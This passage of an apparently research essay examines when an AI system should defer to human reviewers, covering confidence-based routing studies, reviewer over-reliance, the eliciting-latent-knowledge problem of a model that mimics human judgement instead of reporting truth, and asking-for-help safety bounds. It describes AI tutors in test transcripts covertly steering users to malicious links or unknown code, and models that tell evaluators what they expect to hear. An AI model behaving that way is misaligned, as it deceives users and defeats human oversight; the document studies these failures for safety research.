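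There was also less to gain, because the AI was wrong and the human majority right on only 8.9% of the questions. A perfect router, which always picks a correct answer if either source has one, would have raised accuracy by 8.9 points over the AI alone, but the real router added less than a twentieth of that.

Xu and colleagues compared the model's stated confidence with the agreement between its 20 runs. Stated confidence is the number the model gives when asked how sure it is, averaged over the runs that gave the most common answer. After rescaling, it was better calibrated than agreement. Platt scaling, which fits an S-shaped curve to the scores, gave stated confidence a calibration error of 0.048, compared with 0.065 at best for agreement. Isotonic regression, which fits any curve that never falls, gave it the lowest Brier score (the average squared error of the probabilities), at 0.174,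 compared with 0.190 at best for agreement. The researchers used the isotonic version for routing. The agreement figures cover only the multiple-choice questions. In a wider comparison of 39 variants, the size of the stated confidence also separated right answers from wrong ones better than agreement did.

None of the 39 variants worked on the deception transcripts. Right answers received higher scores than wrong ones about 50% of the time, the same as guessing, and rescaling the scores can't fix that.

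### Two conditions for a gain

The effect of routing depends only on the questions that the system passes on and on which exactly one of the two sources is right:

gain over the AI alone = (share passed on where only the human is right) − (share passed on where only the AI is right)

A gain therefore requires the signal to find the system's errors, and it requires human errors not to fall on the same questions. The two studies differ most clearly in the second respect:

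| Questions | AI | Human majority |
|---|---|---|
| Jain and colleagues, all 1,918 | 87.7% | 80.6% |
| Jain and colleagues, 280 least certain | 60.5% | 71.3% |
| Xu and colleagues, all 952 | 68.9% | 49.9% |
| Xu and colleagues, 122 of the least certain | 37.7% | 35.2% |

In both studies, people and the AI were less accurate on the uncertain questions, but the AI's accuracy fell further. The fact-checking raters started 7 points behind the AI, so they ended up more accurate than it on these questions. The raters in the other study started 19 points behind and remained slightly less accurate than the AI. Individually, they answered only 28.4% of the uncertain questions correctly.

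Of those 122 questions, the AI got 46 right and the human majority got 43 right. At least one of them was right on 65, including 19 that only the humans got right and 22 that only the AI did. Compared with keeping the AI's answers, passing all 122 to the humans would have lost three correct answers, while a perfect router would have gained 19.

One rule that Xu and colleagues tried gained five. It used the human answer only if the AI's confidence was below a threshold and no higher than the human's. But the human must answer a question before such a rule can be applied to it, so the rule saves no human time on those questions.

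The signal can also fail when human and AI errors fall on different questions. In one set of transcripts, an AI tutor secretly tried to make its user click a suspicious link, run unknown code or find someone's email address. People detected social manipulation that GPT-5-mini missed, and GPT-5-mini detected technical threats that people missed. Their errors hardly overlapped, but the AI's confidence did not show which cases people would judge better. Xu and colleagues suggest routing cases by the type of threat instead. Similarly, all 12 of the search questions that only the humans got right needed one lookup, while the AI did better on those that required chaining several facts.

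### More room for improvement, but no better routing

Some of the same researchers then looked for tasks on which people and models both make mistakes. Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, a study from October 2026, collected 35,613 judgements from 416 raters on 3,957 questions. The eight datasets covered areas such as cultural knowledge, bias, deception and unsafe plans by AI agents. For each question, the most common answer among three raters counted as the human answer. Humans were right on 62.5% of the questions, close to the accuracy of the two models, Sonnet (from Anthropic) and Gemini:

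| | Sonnet | Gemini |
|---|---|---|
| Model right | 65.3% | 63.4% |
| Only the humans right | 12.7% | 13.2% |
| Only the model right | 15.5% | 14.2% |
| Perfect router | 78.0% | 76.6% |

A perfect router would beat the humans by 15.5 points and Sonnet, the better single source, by 12.7. Part of this gain comes from the choice of tasks, because Shi and colleagues included only datasets on which a screening model scored below 70%. The figures therefore don't show how often people would correct a model in ordinary use. Human errors were less correlated with model errors (0.41) than Sonnet's errors were with Gemini's (0.60), which suggests that a person can add more than a second model can.

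Shi and colleagues routed questions using stated confidence, agreement between five answers, and two measures based on the entropy of those answers. They tested 260 configurations, combining these signals with different datasets, calibration methods and human–model pairings. For each configuration they chose the routing rule that did best on the test questions, which nobody can do in practice. Even so, the result was on average 0.3 points below that of the humans or the model alone, whichever was better. This is a demanding comparison, because the humans may be better on one dataset and the model on another, and a user might not know which in advance.

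Stated confidence was again a weak indicator of which answers were right. A right answer had a 73% chance of having a higher stated confidence than a wrong one for Sonnet, and a 68% chance for Gemini. Agreement among the human raters was a weaker indicator of which human answers were correct, at 64%. Rescaling the scores improved their calibration but did not reliably help to tell right answers from wrong ones.

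Shi and colleagues also tested signals from inside a model. They used Qwen3.5-9B, a small model whose activations they could read, and trained linear and small neural network probes to predict from the activations at the end of an answer whether that answer was correct. They also fine-tuned versions of the model to estimate its confidence, and trained other probes to predict from the question alone whether to use the human or the AI.

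The gains from these methods varied between datasets, and none of them consistently beat the better single source. The hidden-state probes were no more successful at this than stated confidence and agreement were with Sonnet and Gemini. But the two sets of results come from different models, so they don't show which signal is best. Each probe produced a single score, and none of the three studies routed questions by a disagreement pattern.

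In the closest test, a language model router read each question and chose between human and AI based on the strengths Xu and colleagues had observed. It selected more of the human corrections than routing by agreement did, but it also replaced more correct AI answers with wrong human ones, so knowing what kinds of question people tend to be good at was not precise enough to decide which questions to send them.

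### What the reviewer sees

Just telling a reviewer that an AI has deferred a question may change the reviewer's error rate. In 2022, Bondi and colleagues studied how such messages affect human accuracy. Jain and colleagues cite this work when they argue that a person's performance depends on the system that delegates to them.

Jain and colleagues varied the help that raters received. They ran ten versions of the fact-checking task with different raters, about 72 in each. One group worked alone, and the others saw different parts of the AI's output. These are the accuracies of individual raters on the 280 uncertain sentences:

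| What raters saw | AI's verdict right | AI's verdict wrong | All |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing from the AI | 71.3% | 61.5% | 67.3% |
| Search results and selected quotations | 79.3% | 64.0% | 73.3% |
| The same, with reasoning and verdicts | 86% | about 45% | 69.8% |

(The 45% follows from the other figures in its row.)

Raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts did best when the AI was right and worst when it was wrong. Because the AI was wrong on almost 40% of the sentences, this over-reliance cancelled most of the benefit. Showing raters the quotations was the only one of the nine forms of help that significantly improved accuracy overall. It helped when the AI was right and did no detectable harm when it was wrong.

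Two other remedies failed. Raters who saw one AI argument for "accurate" and another for "inaccurate" did not over-rely on either, but they were no more accurate than raters without help. Jain and colleagues suggest that people may have ignored the arguments because there was so much text. In a separate test, raters earned double their hourly pay if at least 80% of their answers were correct, but this didn't reduce their over-reliance on the AI's verdicts.

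In the study by Xu and colleagues, raters saw GPT-5-mini's two most likely answers with a short explanation of each. On the uncertain questions, this raised the accuracy of individual raters from 28.4% to 38.3%, slightly above the AI's 37.7%. Most of the improvement came from questions the AI got right, where accuracy rose by 17.4 points. On questions the AI got wrong, accuracy rose by 5.3 points, which is not statistically significant, and raters adopted the AI's suggestion 61% of the time.

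Shi and colleagues tried to prevent this by showing three candidate answers in random order, without the model's confidence. Human accuracy across all questions barely changed, from 62.5% to 61.7%, but on the questions Sonnet got wrong it fell from 36.7% to 20.6%. The share of questions that only the humans got right therefore fell from 12.7% to about 7%, which nearly halved the accuracy that a perfect router could add to Sonnet's. People can become less useful as a check on the system while their average accuracy stays the same or rises.

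Shi and colleagues describe this comparison as observational, so differences between the groups may have other causes. The model that suggested the answers had no web search, while the Sonnet it was compared with had web search on two factual datasets. On one of these datasets, the suggestions reduced human accuracy by 26.3 points.

Both teams also tried splitting each question into smaller ones and asking people to fill in the parts the model was unsure about. In the study by Xu and colleagues, this helped with long stories but failed on all 17 of the uncertain deception transcripts. In one, a tutor tried to get its user to click a malicious link during a conversation about gardening. GPT-5-mini split this into ten questions about weeds, plants and cats, none of which was about whether the tutor was behaving suspiciously. Shi and colleagues required the model to explain why each part was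 relevant. Overall human accuracy then rose to 64.5%, but it fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini had got wrong. The model had often already filled in nearly everything. On the cultural questions, it answered 96% of the parts, so people mostly reviewed its work.

These results favour giving a reviewer source material but not the answers of A, B and C. If the reviewer sees the majority answer first, the error rate the engineer measures will partly reflect how persuasive that answer is.

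### Reviewers who improve or tire

When Jain and colleagues combined the AI with raters who saw the quotations, accuracy on all 1,918 sentences reached 91.3%, compared with 89.3% for raters without help. Some of this difference may be due to practice, because people from the earlier rounds could take part again.

A third round supports that explanation. The accuracy of individual raters without help had risen from 75.1% to 82.7% on the full set. With these more experienced raters, routing reached 90.3% accuracy without help and 90.5% with the quotations. Showing raters the full output, including verdicts and confidence, now reduced their individual accuracy on the 280 uncertain sentences from 74.1% to 70.0%, and the combined system reached only 88.9%. The best way to help a reviewer may therefore change as the reviewer gains experience.

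People can also become less accurate during a working day. *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* cites a study of 197 radiologists reading mammograms, who correctly cleared 82.7% of healthy cases in the early morning and 71.7% in the late morning. If the error rate of the engineer's reviewer rose by half as many percentage points, the engineer should no longer defer the questions where A stands alone.

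The paper addresses this by letting the human's estimated accuracy depend on time as well as on the question, so p_H(x) becomes p_H(x, t). One version learns a separate "defer" score for each position in a work session. The other uses a recurrent network, which carries information from one question to the next and takes as input whether the human was right the last time the system deferred.

In the main experiment on photographs, a simulated expert followed the accuracy curves of real annotators over 50 steps. For an annotator whose accuracy dropped sharply after step 30, an ordinary deferral system was right 90.4% of the time, and both new versions reached about 93.8%. When the researchers replayed 200 real answers from each of three annotators, the recurrent version gained 3.8, 1.8 and 0.8 points, though the smallest gain could be due to chance. Tests on chest X-rays and hate speech also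 showed improvements, but all the experts were simulated. In the X-ray test, the researchers exaggerated the drift to make the methods easier to compare.

Most of the benefit on the photographs came from learning when the expert usually gets worse. Without feedback on the expert's answers, the recurrent version lost at most 0.36 points. Feedback mattered more when the expert departed from the usual pattern, and it added as much as 0.58 points when the expert's performance dropped unexpectedly. The paper also describes a different approach from 2026, which predicts a person's accuracy from how much work they have already done.

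Feedback comes only from questions the system defers, so a system that has almost stopped deferring can't detect when a tired reviewer recovers. The paper suggests deferring an occasional question to check for this, which requires someone to establish whether the reviewer's answer was right. On questions nobody can check, the engineer would have to assume that the reviewer improves and tires in the same way as on checkable ones.

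## Why a human's answer may repeat one of the candidates

If one of the engineer's candidates is a human simulator, which tracks what a human would say is true, she can already predict her reviewer's answer. Deferring to the reviewer may then give her an answer she already has.

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) illustrates the problem with an imaginary vault where an AI system guards a diamond that people check on by video. Suppose someone replaces the diamond with a convincing fake. A feature that tracks the truth now gives "no" for whether the diamond is still there, but a human simulator gives "yes", because a person watching the video would say so. If the engineer notices the conflict and asks someone watching the video, that person will repeat the simulator's "yes".

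### Selection for human error

Suppose the reviewer is right on 80% of yes/no questions, candidate A is always right, and candidate B always gives the reviewer's answer. A and B then differ on exactly the 20% of questions that the reviewer gets wrong. These are the flagged questions, so the reviewer's accuracy on them is zero.

A real simulator would be less exact. If B matches the reviewer 90% of the time, regardless of whether the reviewer is right, 1,000 questions divide as follows:

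| Reviewer | B matches the reviewer | Questions | B's answer | Flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| right | yes | 720 | right | no |
| right | no | 80 | wrong | yes |
| wrong | yes | 180 | wrong | yes |
| wrong | no | 20 | right | no |

The candidates differ on 260 questions (26%), and the reviewer is right on 80 of those (about 31%). The reviewer is right on 97% of the other 740.

The result hardly depends on how B's mismatches with the reviewer are spread. Even if all 100 fell on questions the reviewer gets right, the reviewer would be right on only 100 of the 300 flagged questions. The reviewer can be right on more than half of the flagged questions only if B matches the reviewer less often than the reviewer is right, which here means less than 80% of the time. This is because the reviewer agrees with both A and B or with neither when they agree with each other, so any difference in how often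 the reviewer agrees with each must come from the flagged questions.

Errors in A weaken the selection. If A is right only 90% of the time, and its errors are independent of B's and the reviewer's, the reviewer is right on 47% of the flagged questions and A is right on 76%.

Something similar happens with real data. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (Nahum, Calderon and colleagues, 2024) compared the human labels in four datasets with the combined verdict of four language models. Each label records whether one text is factually consistent with another. Two of the researchers then relabelled every disputed example without seeing the original label or the models' verdict.

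| Dataset | Human labels the models disputed | Share of disputed labels that were wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries (MNBM) | 39.4% | 43% |
| Dialogue (BEGIN) | 34.4% | 62% |
| Fact verification (VitaminC) | 17.5% | 46% |
| Paraphrases (PAWS) | 22.5% | 28% |

The known errors made up only 6% to 21% of all labels, so the labels that the models disagreed with were more likely than average to be wrong. Where the models' confidence in the opposite label exceeded 95%, more than two thirds of the human labels were wrong. The shares in the table are well below 100% because the models also made many mistakes.

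### What the deferral rule recommends

Add a third candidate, C, that always gives the same answer as B. The majority answer is then the simulator's, and it is wrong on every flagged question. With a consultation fee of 0.05 and a reject cost of 0.2, the flagged questions among 1,000 add the following to the loss:

| Response to flagged questions | Exact simulator (200 flagged) | 90% match (260 flagged) |
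|---|---|---|
| Give the majority answer | 200 | 260 |
| Defer | 210 | 193 |
| Toss a coin between the two answers | 100 | 130 |
| Abstain | 40 | 52 |

The optimal rule defers if the human's accuracy minus the fee exceeds the system's accuracy. With the exact simulator, both accuracies are zero, so deferring only wastes the fee. With the 90% match, the rule defers because 0.31 − 0.05 is greater than zero, but this depends on the majority answer being so bad. If the default answer came from a coin toss, the rule would not defer in either case, and abstaining is cheaper still. A's answer would cost nothing, but the engineer doesn't know to trust A.

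An engineer who assumed that the reviewer's overall accuracy of 80% also applied to flagged questions would expect deferring to produce a loss of 0.25 per question, or 65 for the 260 questions. The actual loss is 193. With the exact simulator, a system that defers every flagged question has the same 80% accuracy as the reviewer, so A's better knowledge is wasted.

In the second case, reversing the reviewer's answer would give the right answer on 69% of the flagged questions. But the engineer would know to reverse it only if she already knew that one side of the split was a simulator and the other tracked the truth.

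### Questions on which people have no opinion

Burns's test for finding the simulator uses questions that humans can't answer. The simulator should stay near 50/50 on these questions, while the model's own belief should be confident.

A commenter objected that a human simulator could be quite confident on questions where the two features disagree, especially if people think they have all the relevant information but have missed something subtle or been deceived. The fake diamond is such a case. Burns agreed that people are often confident when they shouldn't be, but replied that the engineer can choose questions on which people have no real opinion. The commenter accepted that this might work.

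I think Burns's reply answers the objection, at least for identifying the simulator. The engineer doesn't need to know the correct answers to her test questions, only that people have no view on them. Some evidence also suggests that a human-belief signal can be distinct from a truth signal. In their study of role-play, Sturgeon and colleagues trained a probe to separate falsehoods that people of a given era believed from falsehoods they didn't believe. Its direction was nearly perpendicular to the truth probe's.

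The test requires calibrated probabilities, though, and current methods don't reliably provide them. Contrast-consistent search even penalizes probabilities near 50/50, which are the ones the test is meant to detect. Burns and colleagues list better calibration as a possible improvement.

Canavan and colleagues tested this kind of overconfidence by mixing solutions to arithmetic problems with political value judgements, which have no objectively correct answer. A good method would give the value judgements intermediate scores. They measured how much of the variance in the scores came from the arithmetic, with 50% meaning that the scores varied equally for both kinds of statement. No method that worked without labels, or with labels only from easier tasks, reached 60%, although some ranked the arithmetic solutions well. This shows that a probe's confidence can be a poor indicator of whether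 a question has a definite answer, but it doesn't test Burns's proposal directly, because people do have opinions on politics.

A simulator might also give definite answers where people are unsure. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*, on proposals for getting AI systems to report what they know, describes a hypothetical reporter that works out what a human would consider possible and picks one possibility at random as its answer.

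Even a successful test only rules out the unsure candidate. A confident candidate may still not be the model's belief, since a probe that detects whether a question mentions a river would also be confident. The commenter also suggested that a deceptive model might not represent the truth at all in the activations the engineer reads, in which case none of her candidates would be its belief.

Suppose the test works anyway, and the engineer concludes that B is the simulator and A is the belief. She can now use A's answer on flagged questions, but the reviewer is no more useful than before. When people have no opinion on a question, the reviewer can only guess, so deferring has an expected loss of 0.55, including the fee. On the question about the fake diamond, the reviewer is confidently wrong. Burns's reply helps her choose a candidate but gives her no reason to ask a human about a particular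 flagged question.

### A better-equipped reviewer

A reviewer with more time, better tools or other evidence may give a different answer from the human that B simulates. In the example with the exact simulator, suppose these advantages correct some of the reviewer's errors and add no new ones. If overall accuracy rises from 80% to 90%, the reviewer is right on half of the flagged questions. Deferring has a lower expected loss than abstaining only if the reviewer is right on more than 85% of the flagged questions, which requires an overall accuracy above 97%. If the extra work raises the fee from 0.05 to 0.15, overall accuracy must exceed 99%.

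The help therefore has to correct the particular mistakes that the simulator copies. Sometimes time and care are enough. Nahum and colleagues corrected one label that had marked a statement as inconsistent with its source. The statement was that Hillary Clinton was the nominee in 2016, and the source contained exactly that information. In other cases people need new observations. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of Neptune, whose position astronomers had inferred from irregularities in the orbit of Uranus. In 1846 Johann Galle observed it through a telescope, about one degree from the calculated position. His observation was new evidence because it depended on where the planet was rather than on what astronomers already thought.

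A reviewer with access to the data may still be unable to give an independent answer. In another of their examples, a drone sends its laser distance measurements to a human, who sees the same points as the AI system but can't interpret them. Giving this reviewer unlimited time wouldn't make the answer more independent.

Asking more people of the same kind can make the majority answer more likely to repeat the simulator's mistake. Suppose five reviewers each have a 70% chance of sharing that mistake on a flagged question, independently of each other. Their majority will repeat it 84% of the time. Consistent answers don't show that people are right, either. *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models* reports that when five annotators judged which of two blog posts a man had written, the human labels were perfectly consistent but only 60% accurate on the test set. The method that used no human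 labels reached 80%.

The simulator also must not learn to predict the better-equipped reviewer's answers. If B gave the answers of that reviewer, who is right 90% of the time, A and B would differ on exactly the 10% of questions the reviewer gets wrong, and the reviewer's accuracy on flagged questions would again be zero.

Christiano and colleagues consider several ways to improve the human and describe how the problem could survive each one. First, a person secretly tampers with the vault and then labels the video. This person might exploit one of a hundred software weaknesses that an observer would not think to check. A simulator of the ordinary observer would fail on these examples, but a simulator of an ideally thorough observer, who checks all hundred, would not. Next, AI assistants help people make scientific discoveries, so that they understand attacks no unaided person could. But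 training might still give the vault's AI system knowledge that this process can't reach with comparable resources. Finally, people might adopt whichever model of the world makes the best predictions, but if that model has no concept of a diamond, they couldn't use it to answer the question. The three researchers construct these worst cases to find out whether a method can fail, and they don't estimate how likely the cases are.

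Friedl and colleagues prove a related result about systems that learn from an evaluator's feedback. They call a system robustly capable if it chooses the best policy for its objective however conditions change. If the evaluator makes mistakes during training that the system can learn to predict, every robustly capable system will give the evaluator's answers instead of reporting its own beliefs. If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce a system that gives the evaluator's answers, unless the method favours honest systems in some other way. Better reviewers would leave fewer errors to copy, but that alone wouldn't rule out such a system. The theorems cover a system's answers, not the features an engineer can find in its activations.

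### Stopping without an answer

Abstaining has the lowest loss in both columns of the table above, and that loss doesn't depend on what the reviewer knows. Disagreement between the candidates can be a reason to withhold an action even if nobody can say which is right. Similarly, Christiano and colleagues argue that if the system in the vault example ever reported that the video was misleading, people could reject its plan without understanding how the tampering worked.

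Friedl and colleagues discuss computer code with faults too subtle for a human engineer to detect. Suppose A judges such code to be faulty, while B and C judge it to be correct. If the system defers, the reviewer reads the code, finds nothing wrong and approves it for use. If the system abstains, the code stays out of use until someone finds better evidence. A test could provide that evidence. If it costs 0.1 and gives the wrong result 5% of the time, its expected cost is 0.15, less than the reject cost of 0.2. The test is useful because its errors aren't correlated with the reviewer's.

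Stopping can also do harm. With the exact simulator, one action in five would have to wait. For a patient who needs urgent treatment, waiting may be as harmful as a wrong decision, and a single fixed reject cost would then be misleading.

"Defer to humans" is therefore ambiguous. In learning to defer, it means using the human's answer. It can also mean letting people decide whether to act, wait or pay for more evidence, without treating their opinion as the answer. A reviewer who knows that the candidates conflict, and that one of them may be predicting human opinion, could decide to wait even if they feel sure of their own answer.

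People can also contribute something other than a label. *Experts Rise Where LLMs Disagree* (2026) uses disagreement between language models to direct experts to the categories in an annotation guide that need attention. Depending on the version of the procedure, the experts check and edit proposed definitions, answer clarifying questions about them, or label examples and explain their reasons. Experts can decide what a category in their own guide should mean, but the answer to a factual question, such as whether the diamond is still in the vault, doesn't depend on their opinion.

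## Using each deferral to rule out candidates

The deferral rule compares the human's expected loss with the system's, one question at a time. It ignores how the reviewer's answer can help with later questions. When A and B give opposite answers, a reliable answer from the reviewer is also evidence about which of them to trust later, and the engineer gets this evidence for the same fee. The reviewer's answer can't distinguish between A and B on a question where they made the same prediction.

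### Counting labels

In the simplest case, exactly one of eight candidates is always right and the labels contain no errors. The engineer picks a question that splits the candidates four against four, and the label eliminates four of them. A second question that splits the remaining four evenly leaves two, and a third label leaves one. If every question split the candidates evenly, 20 labels would narrow the million candidates in Roger's estimate to one.

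Even splits may be hard to find. If every available question only separates one candidate from the others, a label usually eliminates just one candidate. She then needs 4.4 labels on average and sometimes seven.

Labels that are sometimes wrong shift the odds between candidates without eliminating any. Suppose one of two candidates, A and B, is always right, and labels are right 80% of the time. A label that agrees with A and not B is four times as likely if A is the right candidate (0.8 against 0.2), so it multiplies the odds in A's favour by 4. Starting from even odds, three such labels give 4³, or 64 to 1. A label for B divides the odds by 4, so the odds depend only on the difference between the number of labels for A and for B. Waiting until one candidate leads by three labels takes 4.8 labels on average and selects the wrong candidate one time in 65.

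Collecting these labels can be worthwhile even when each deferral, taken alone, is worse than abstaining. With a fee of 0.05 and a reject cost of 0.2, deferring has an expected loss of 0.25, so the engineer should abstain on a one-off question. But if she expects 100 questions on which A and B differ, abstaining on all of them adds 20 to the loss. Deferring until one candidate leads by three adds about 1.2, and giving that candidate's answer to the rest adds about 1.5, for a total of 2.7. The 1.5 is an average, since she usually makes no errors on the remaining questions but gets all of them wrong one time in 65.

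### Labels that push the odds the wrong way

The factor of 4 depends on the reviewer's accuracy on questions where A and B differ, not on the reviewer's overall accuracy. If B is a human simulator, the first can be far lower than the second, as in the earlier example (31% against 80%). The table shows what happens if A is the right candidate and the engineer uses the factor of 4 regardless:

| Reviewer's accuracy on flagged questions | Typical split of ten labels (A to B) | Resulting odds | Chance that A is first to lead by three |
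|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 8 to 2 | 4,096 to 1 for A | 98% |
| 50% | 5 to 5 | even | 50% |
| 31% | 3 to 7 | 256 to 1 for B | 8% |
| 0% (exact simulator) | 0 to 10 | about a million to 1 for B | 0% |

In the last two rows, more labels make her more certain of the wrong candidate. At an accuracy of 31%, a label for A should multiply A's odds by 0.31/0.69, or 0.45, but she would need trusted labels for flagged questions to know that.

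She may notice that something is wrong if the labels fit too well. A reviewer who errs 20% of the time should sometimes contradict the right candidate, so if B were right, she would see 14 labels in a row for B only 4% of the time. With the less exact simulator, the labels match B 69% of the time instead of the expected 80%, and she would need around 100 labels to detect the difference reliably.

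### An imitator that asks when its models disagree

Cohen, Hutter and Nanda (2022), in *Fully General Online Imitation Learning*, combine acting, asking and learning in one procedure. Their learner imitates a demonstrator, such as a person whose job it is taking over. It starts with a list of models of the demonstrator, each with a prior weight. Given everything that has happened so far, each model assigns a probability to every possible action. At each step, the learner does the following:

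1. Multiply each model's weight by the probability it gave to the demonstrator's latest choice, if the demonstrator made one. The learner's own actions don't count as evidence.
2. Rank the models by weight. Keep a model if its weight is at least α times the combined weight of that model and all those ranked above it.
3. For each action, find the lowest probability that any of the kept models gives it, and take the action with that probability.
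4. With whatever probability is left over, ask the demonstrator to choose.

For example, suppose α is 0.1 and four models have weights of 0.6, 0.3, 0.07 and 0.03. The learner keeps the two heaviest. If one gives "yes" a probability of 0.9 and the other 0.6, the learner answers "yes" with probability 0.6, answers "no" with probability 0.1, and asks with probability 0.3. It never asks when the kept models assign identical probabilities, and it always asks when one gives "yes" a probability of 1 and the other gives it 0. If the candidates only output "yes" or "no", this is equivalent to the unanimity rule, except that each deferral can also remove candidates.

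Writing θₜ for the probability of asking at step t, Cohen and colleagues prove that

E[θ₀³ + θ₁³ + θ₂³ + …] ≤ |𝒜| · α⁻³ · (24/w + 12)

where |𝒜| is the number of possible actions and w is the prior weight of the model that matches the demonstrator. An infinite sum can only stay finite if its terms shrink towards zero, so the learner asks less and less often, although it may never stop entirely. The bound itself is very loose. For eight equally weighted candidates, two answers and α = 0.01, it is 408 million. Yet if the candidates only output "yes" or "no" and the demonstrator always agrees with one of them, the learner asks at most seven times, because each question it asks eliminates at least one candidate. Cohen and colleagues don't know whether a better bound is possible.

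They also simulated a travel agent who chooses restaurants for three clients. The learner had about half a million models of her, which differed in how often each client should get features such as a Michelin star. A client would quit if the recommendations clearly didn't match their wishes. Over 20 runs of 32,768 steps, the learner asked her roughly 487 times per run on average, and no client quit. Clients made requests in only three eighths of the steps, so the learner asked for help with roughly 4% of requests.

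The guarantees require one of the models to match the demonstrator's true policy. If one does, it stays among the kept models throughout with probability at least 1 − α/w, which is 92% in the example with eight candidates. The learner's choices then converge to the demonstrator's, and events that would have been very unlikely under the demonstrator stay unlikely under the learner. Cohen and colleagues concede that assuming an exact match is often unrealistic, since any computational model of a person will differ from the person. α is also hard to choose, because it should be a few orders of magnitude below w, which is unknown. If no model is right, the kept models may agree on a wrong prediction, in which case the learner won't ask.

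This assumption is a problem for the engineer if the demonstrator is her human reviewer, because the candidate that matches the reviewer's policy is then the human simulator. The better the method works, the more reliably it will keep the simulator and discard the candidate that tracks the truth. It would find the truth-tracking candidate only if the demonstrator supplied trusted labels.

### Training candidates to differ

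In *Diversify and Disambiguate*, the 2022 paper with the cow-in-the-desert example, the classifiers are output heads of a single network. To make the heads differ on unlabelled examples, Lee and colleagues added a training penalty for mutual information between them, which measures how much one head's prediction reveals about another's. A penalty for agreement alone could have produced a head and its exact opposite, which rely on the same feature. The mutual information penalty discourages such pairs because each head's prediction reveals the other's.

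In one test, the network had to distinguish waterbirds from land birds, and in the training photographs every waterbird appeared against water and every land bird against land. Lee and colleagues measured accuracy on the hardest combination of bird and background, using two heads or two separate networks:

| Method | Accuracy on the hardest combination |
|---|---|
| Ordinary ensemble | 34.8% |
| Ordinary ensemble, best member chosen with labels | 36.0% |
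| Heads trained to differ, best head chosen with labels | 82.4% |

Labels barely helped the ordinary ensemble, probably because both its members had learned to recognize the background. When Lee and colleagues joined pictures of handwritten digits to pictures of cars and trucks, a single label was enough to identify the better head. The method did worse on photographs of celebrities, reaching 55.0% on the hardest group, while an older method reached 81.1% when the researchers tuned it using group labels.

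These were small classifiers, and later evidence from language models is less encouraging. In the 2026 tests by Canavan and colleagues, pooling many probes only partly fixed the problem. *Diversify and Disambiguate* also selects only once, before the system goes into use. Later theory considers systems that keep making queries while they operate, including some for which a single mistake may be irreversible.

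### Asking a mentor before an irreversible mistake

In *Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help*, Plaut, Zhu and Russell (2024) study an agent that can ask a mentor what to do. Each action has some probability of avoiding catastrophe in that round, and the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe is the product of these probabilities across rounds. The agent never observes the probabilities, so it learns only from the mentor's choices.

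Their first result is that, in the worst case, an agent that asks about a shrinking share of situations is almost certain to cause a catastrophe eventually, even if the mentor is perfectly safe. The proof divides the possible situations into many sections, so that the mentor's answer in one section carries no information about the right action in another. If there are far more sections than questions to the mentor, the agent has to guess in most of them. Each wrong guess adds only a small risk, but over enough rounds these risks add up to a near-certain catastrophe.

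The positive result needs two further assumptions. The mentor's policy must belong to a known class that is simple enough to learn in the ordinary setting, where there are no catastrophes. The mentor's choices must also carry over between similar situations. Using the mentor's action from situation x′ in situation x may change the chance of safety by at most L times the distance between them, for some constant L. The agent follows a policy learned from the mentor's past answers, but asks the mentor if the mentor has never chosen the proposed action in a sufficiently similar situation. Under these assumptions, the agent's overall chance of avoiding catastrophe approaches the mentor's as the number of rounds grows, while the share of rounds in which it asks falls towards zero.

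Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, extend this to environments where an action can permanently change which situations the agent will face. The agent must earn rewards as well as avoid catastrophe. They prove that its average reward approaches the mentor's and that the share of steps on which it asks for help again goes to zero. They also show that the asking rule can be added to any algorithm that learns well enough when mistakes are harmless.

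The share may fall extremely slowly. If n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation, the 2024 bound on the share shrinks in proportion to T^(−1/(4n+2)) over T rounds, ignoring a logarithmic factor, and the 2025 bound in proportion to T^(−1/(2n+2)). The table shows how many times as many rounds it takes to halve each bound:

| Dimensions | 2024 bound | 2025 bound |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 64 | 16 |
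| 2 | 1,024 | 64 |
| 10 | 4.4 trillion | 4.2 million |

A language model's activations have thousands of dimensions, so the reduction the bounds guarantee is close to zero. An agent could do much better than a worst-case bound if the situations it meets vary in only a few ways.

The mentor doesn't have to be optimal, but the agent is only guaranteed to be about as safe as the mentor. Plaut and colleagues suggest that it may be better to avoid applications that have no mentor who is almost always safe. A mentor who trusts the video of the fake diamond would pass that mistake on to the agent.

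These agents ask when a situation is unfamiliar, not when candidates disagree. An engineer could use both signals, because unfamiliarity can be a reason to ask even when all her candidates agree. The unfamiliarity signal wouldn't help with a familiar-looking question on which the candidates and the mentor share a misconception.

### Limited experts and missing feedback

An engineer who learns from deferrals during use gets labels only for the questions she defers, and her reviewers can answer only a limited number. Saketos, Réveillard and colleagues (2026) model both problems in *To Defer or Not to Defer?*. Each question arrives with a language model's answer and one of K confidence levels. The system either gives that answer, and gets no feedback on whether it was right, or sends the question to a queue for an expert. After the expert reviews the question, the system receives the correct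 answer.

Learning from simple averages can make the system stop deferring when it should continue. Suppose the model is right on 60% of the questions at some level, and deferring is worthwhile whenever its accuracy is below 75%. If the first labelled answer is right, the estimated accuracy is 100%, so the system stops deferring at that level and never gets the labels that would correct the estimate.

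Saketos and colleagues therefore use a lower confidence bound, roughly the lowest accuracy still plausible given the labels so far. It starts at zero, which favours deferral until there is evidence the model is reliable. Over 100,000 questions, and ignoring the queue, the system would need 49 correct answers and no errors at one level before the bound passed 75%.

The system should also defer less as the queue grows, because each deferral adds a penalty for the review and makes later questions wait longer. In the main experiments, the penalty is 1 for an error, 0.25 for a review and 0.03 per question for each round of waiting, and an expert completes a review in 35% of rounds. When the queue is empty, the optimal policy defers the last question of a run if the model's accuracy is below 69%. When seven questions are already waiting, it defers that question only if the accuracy is below 9%.

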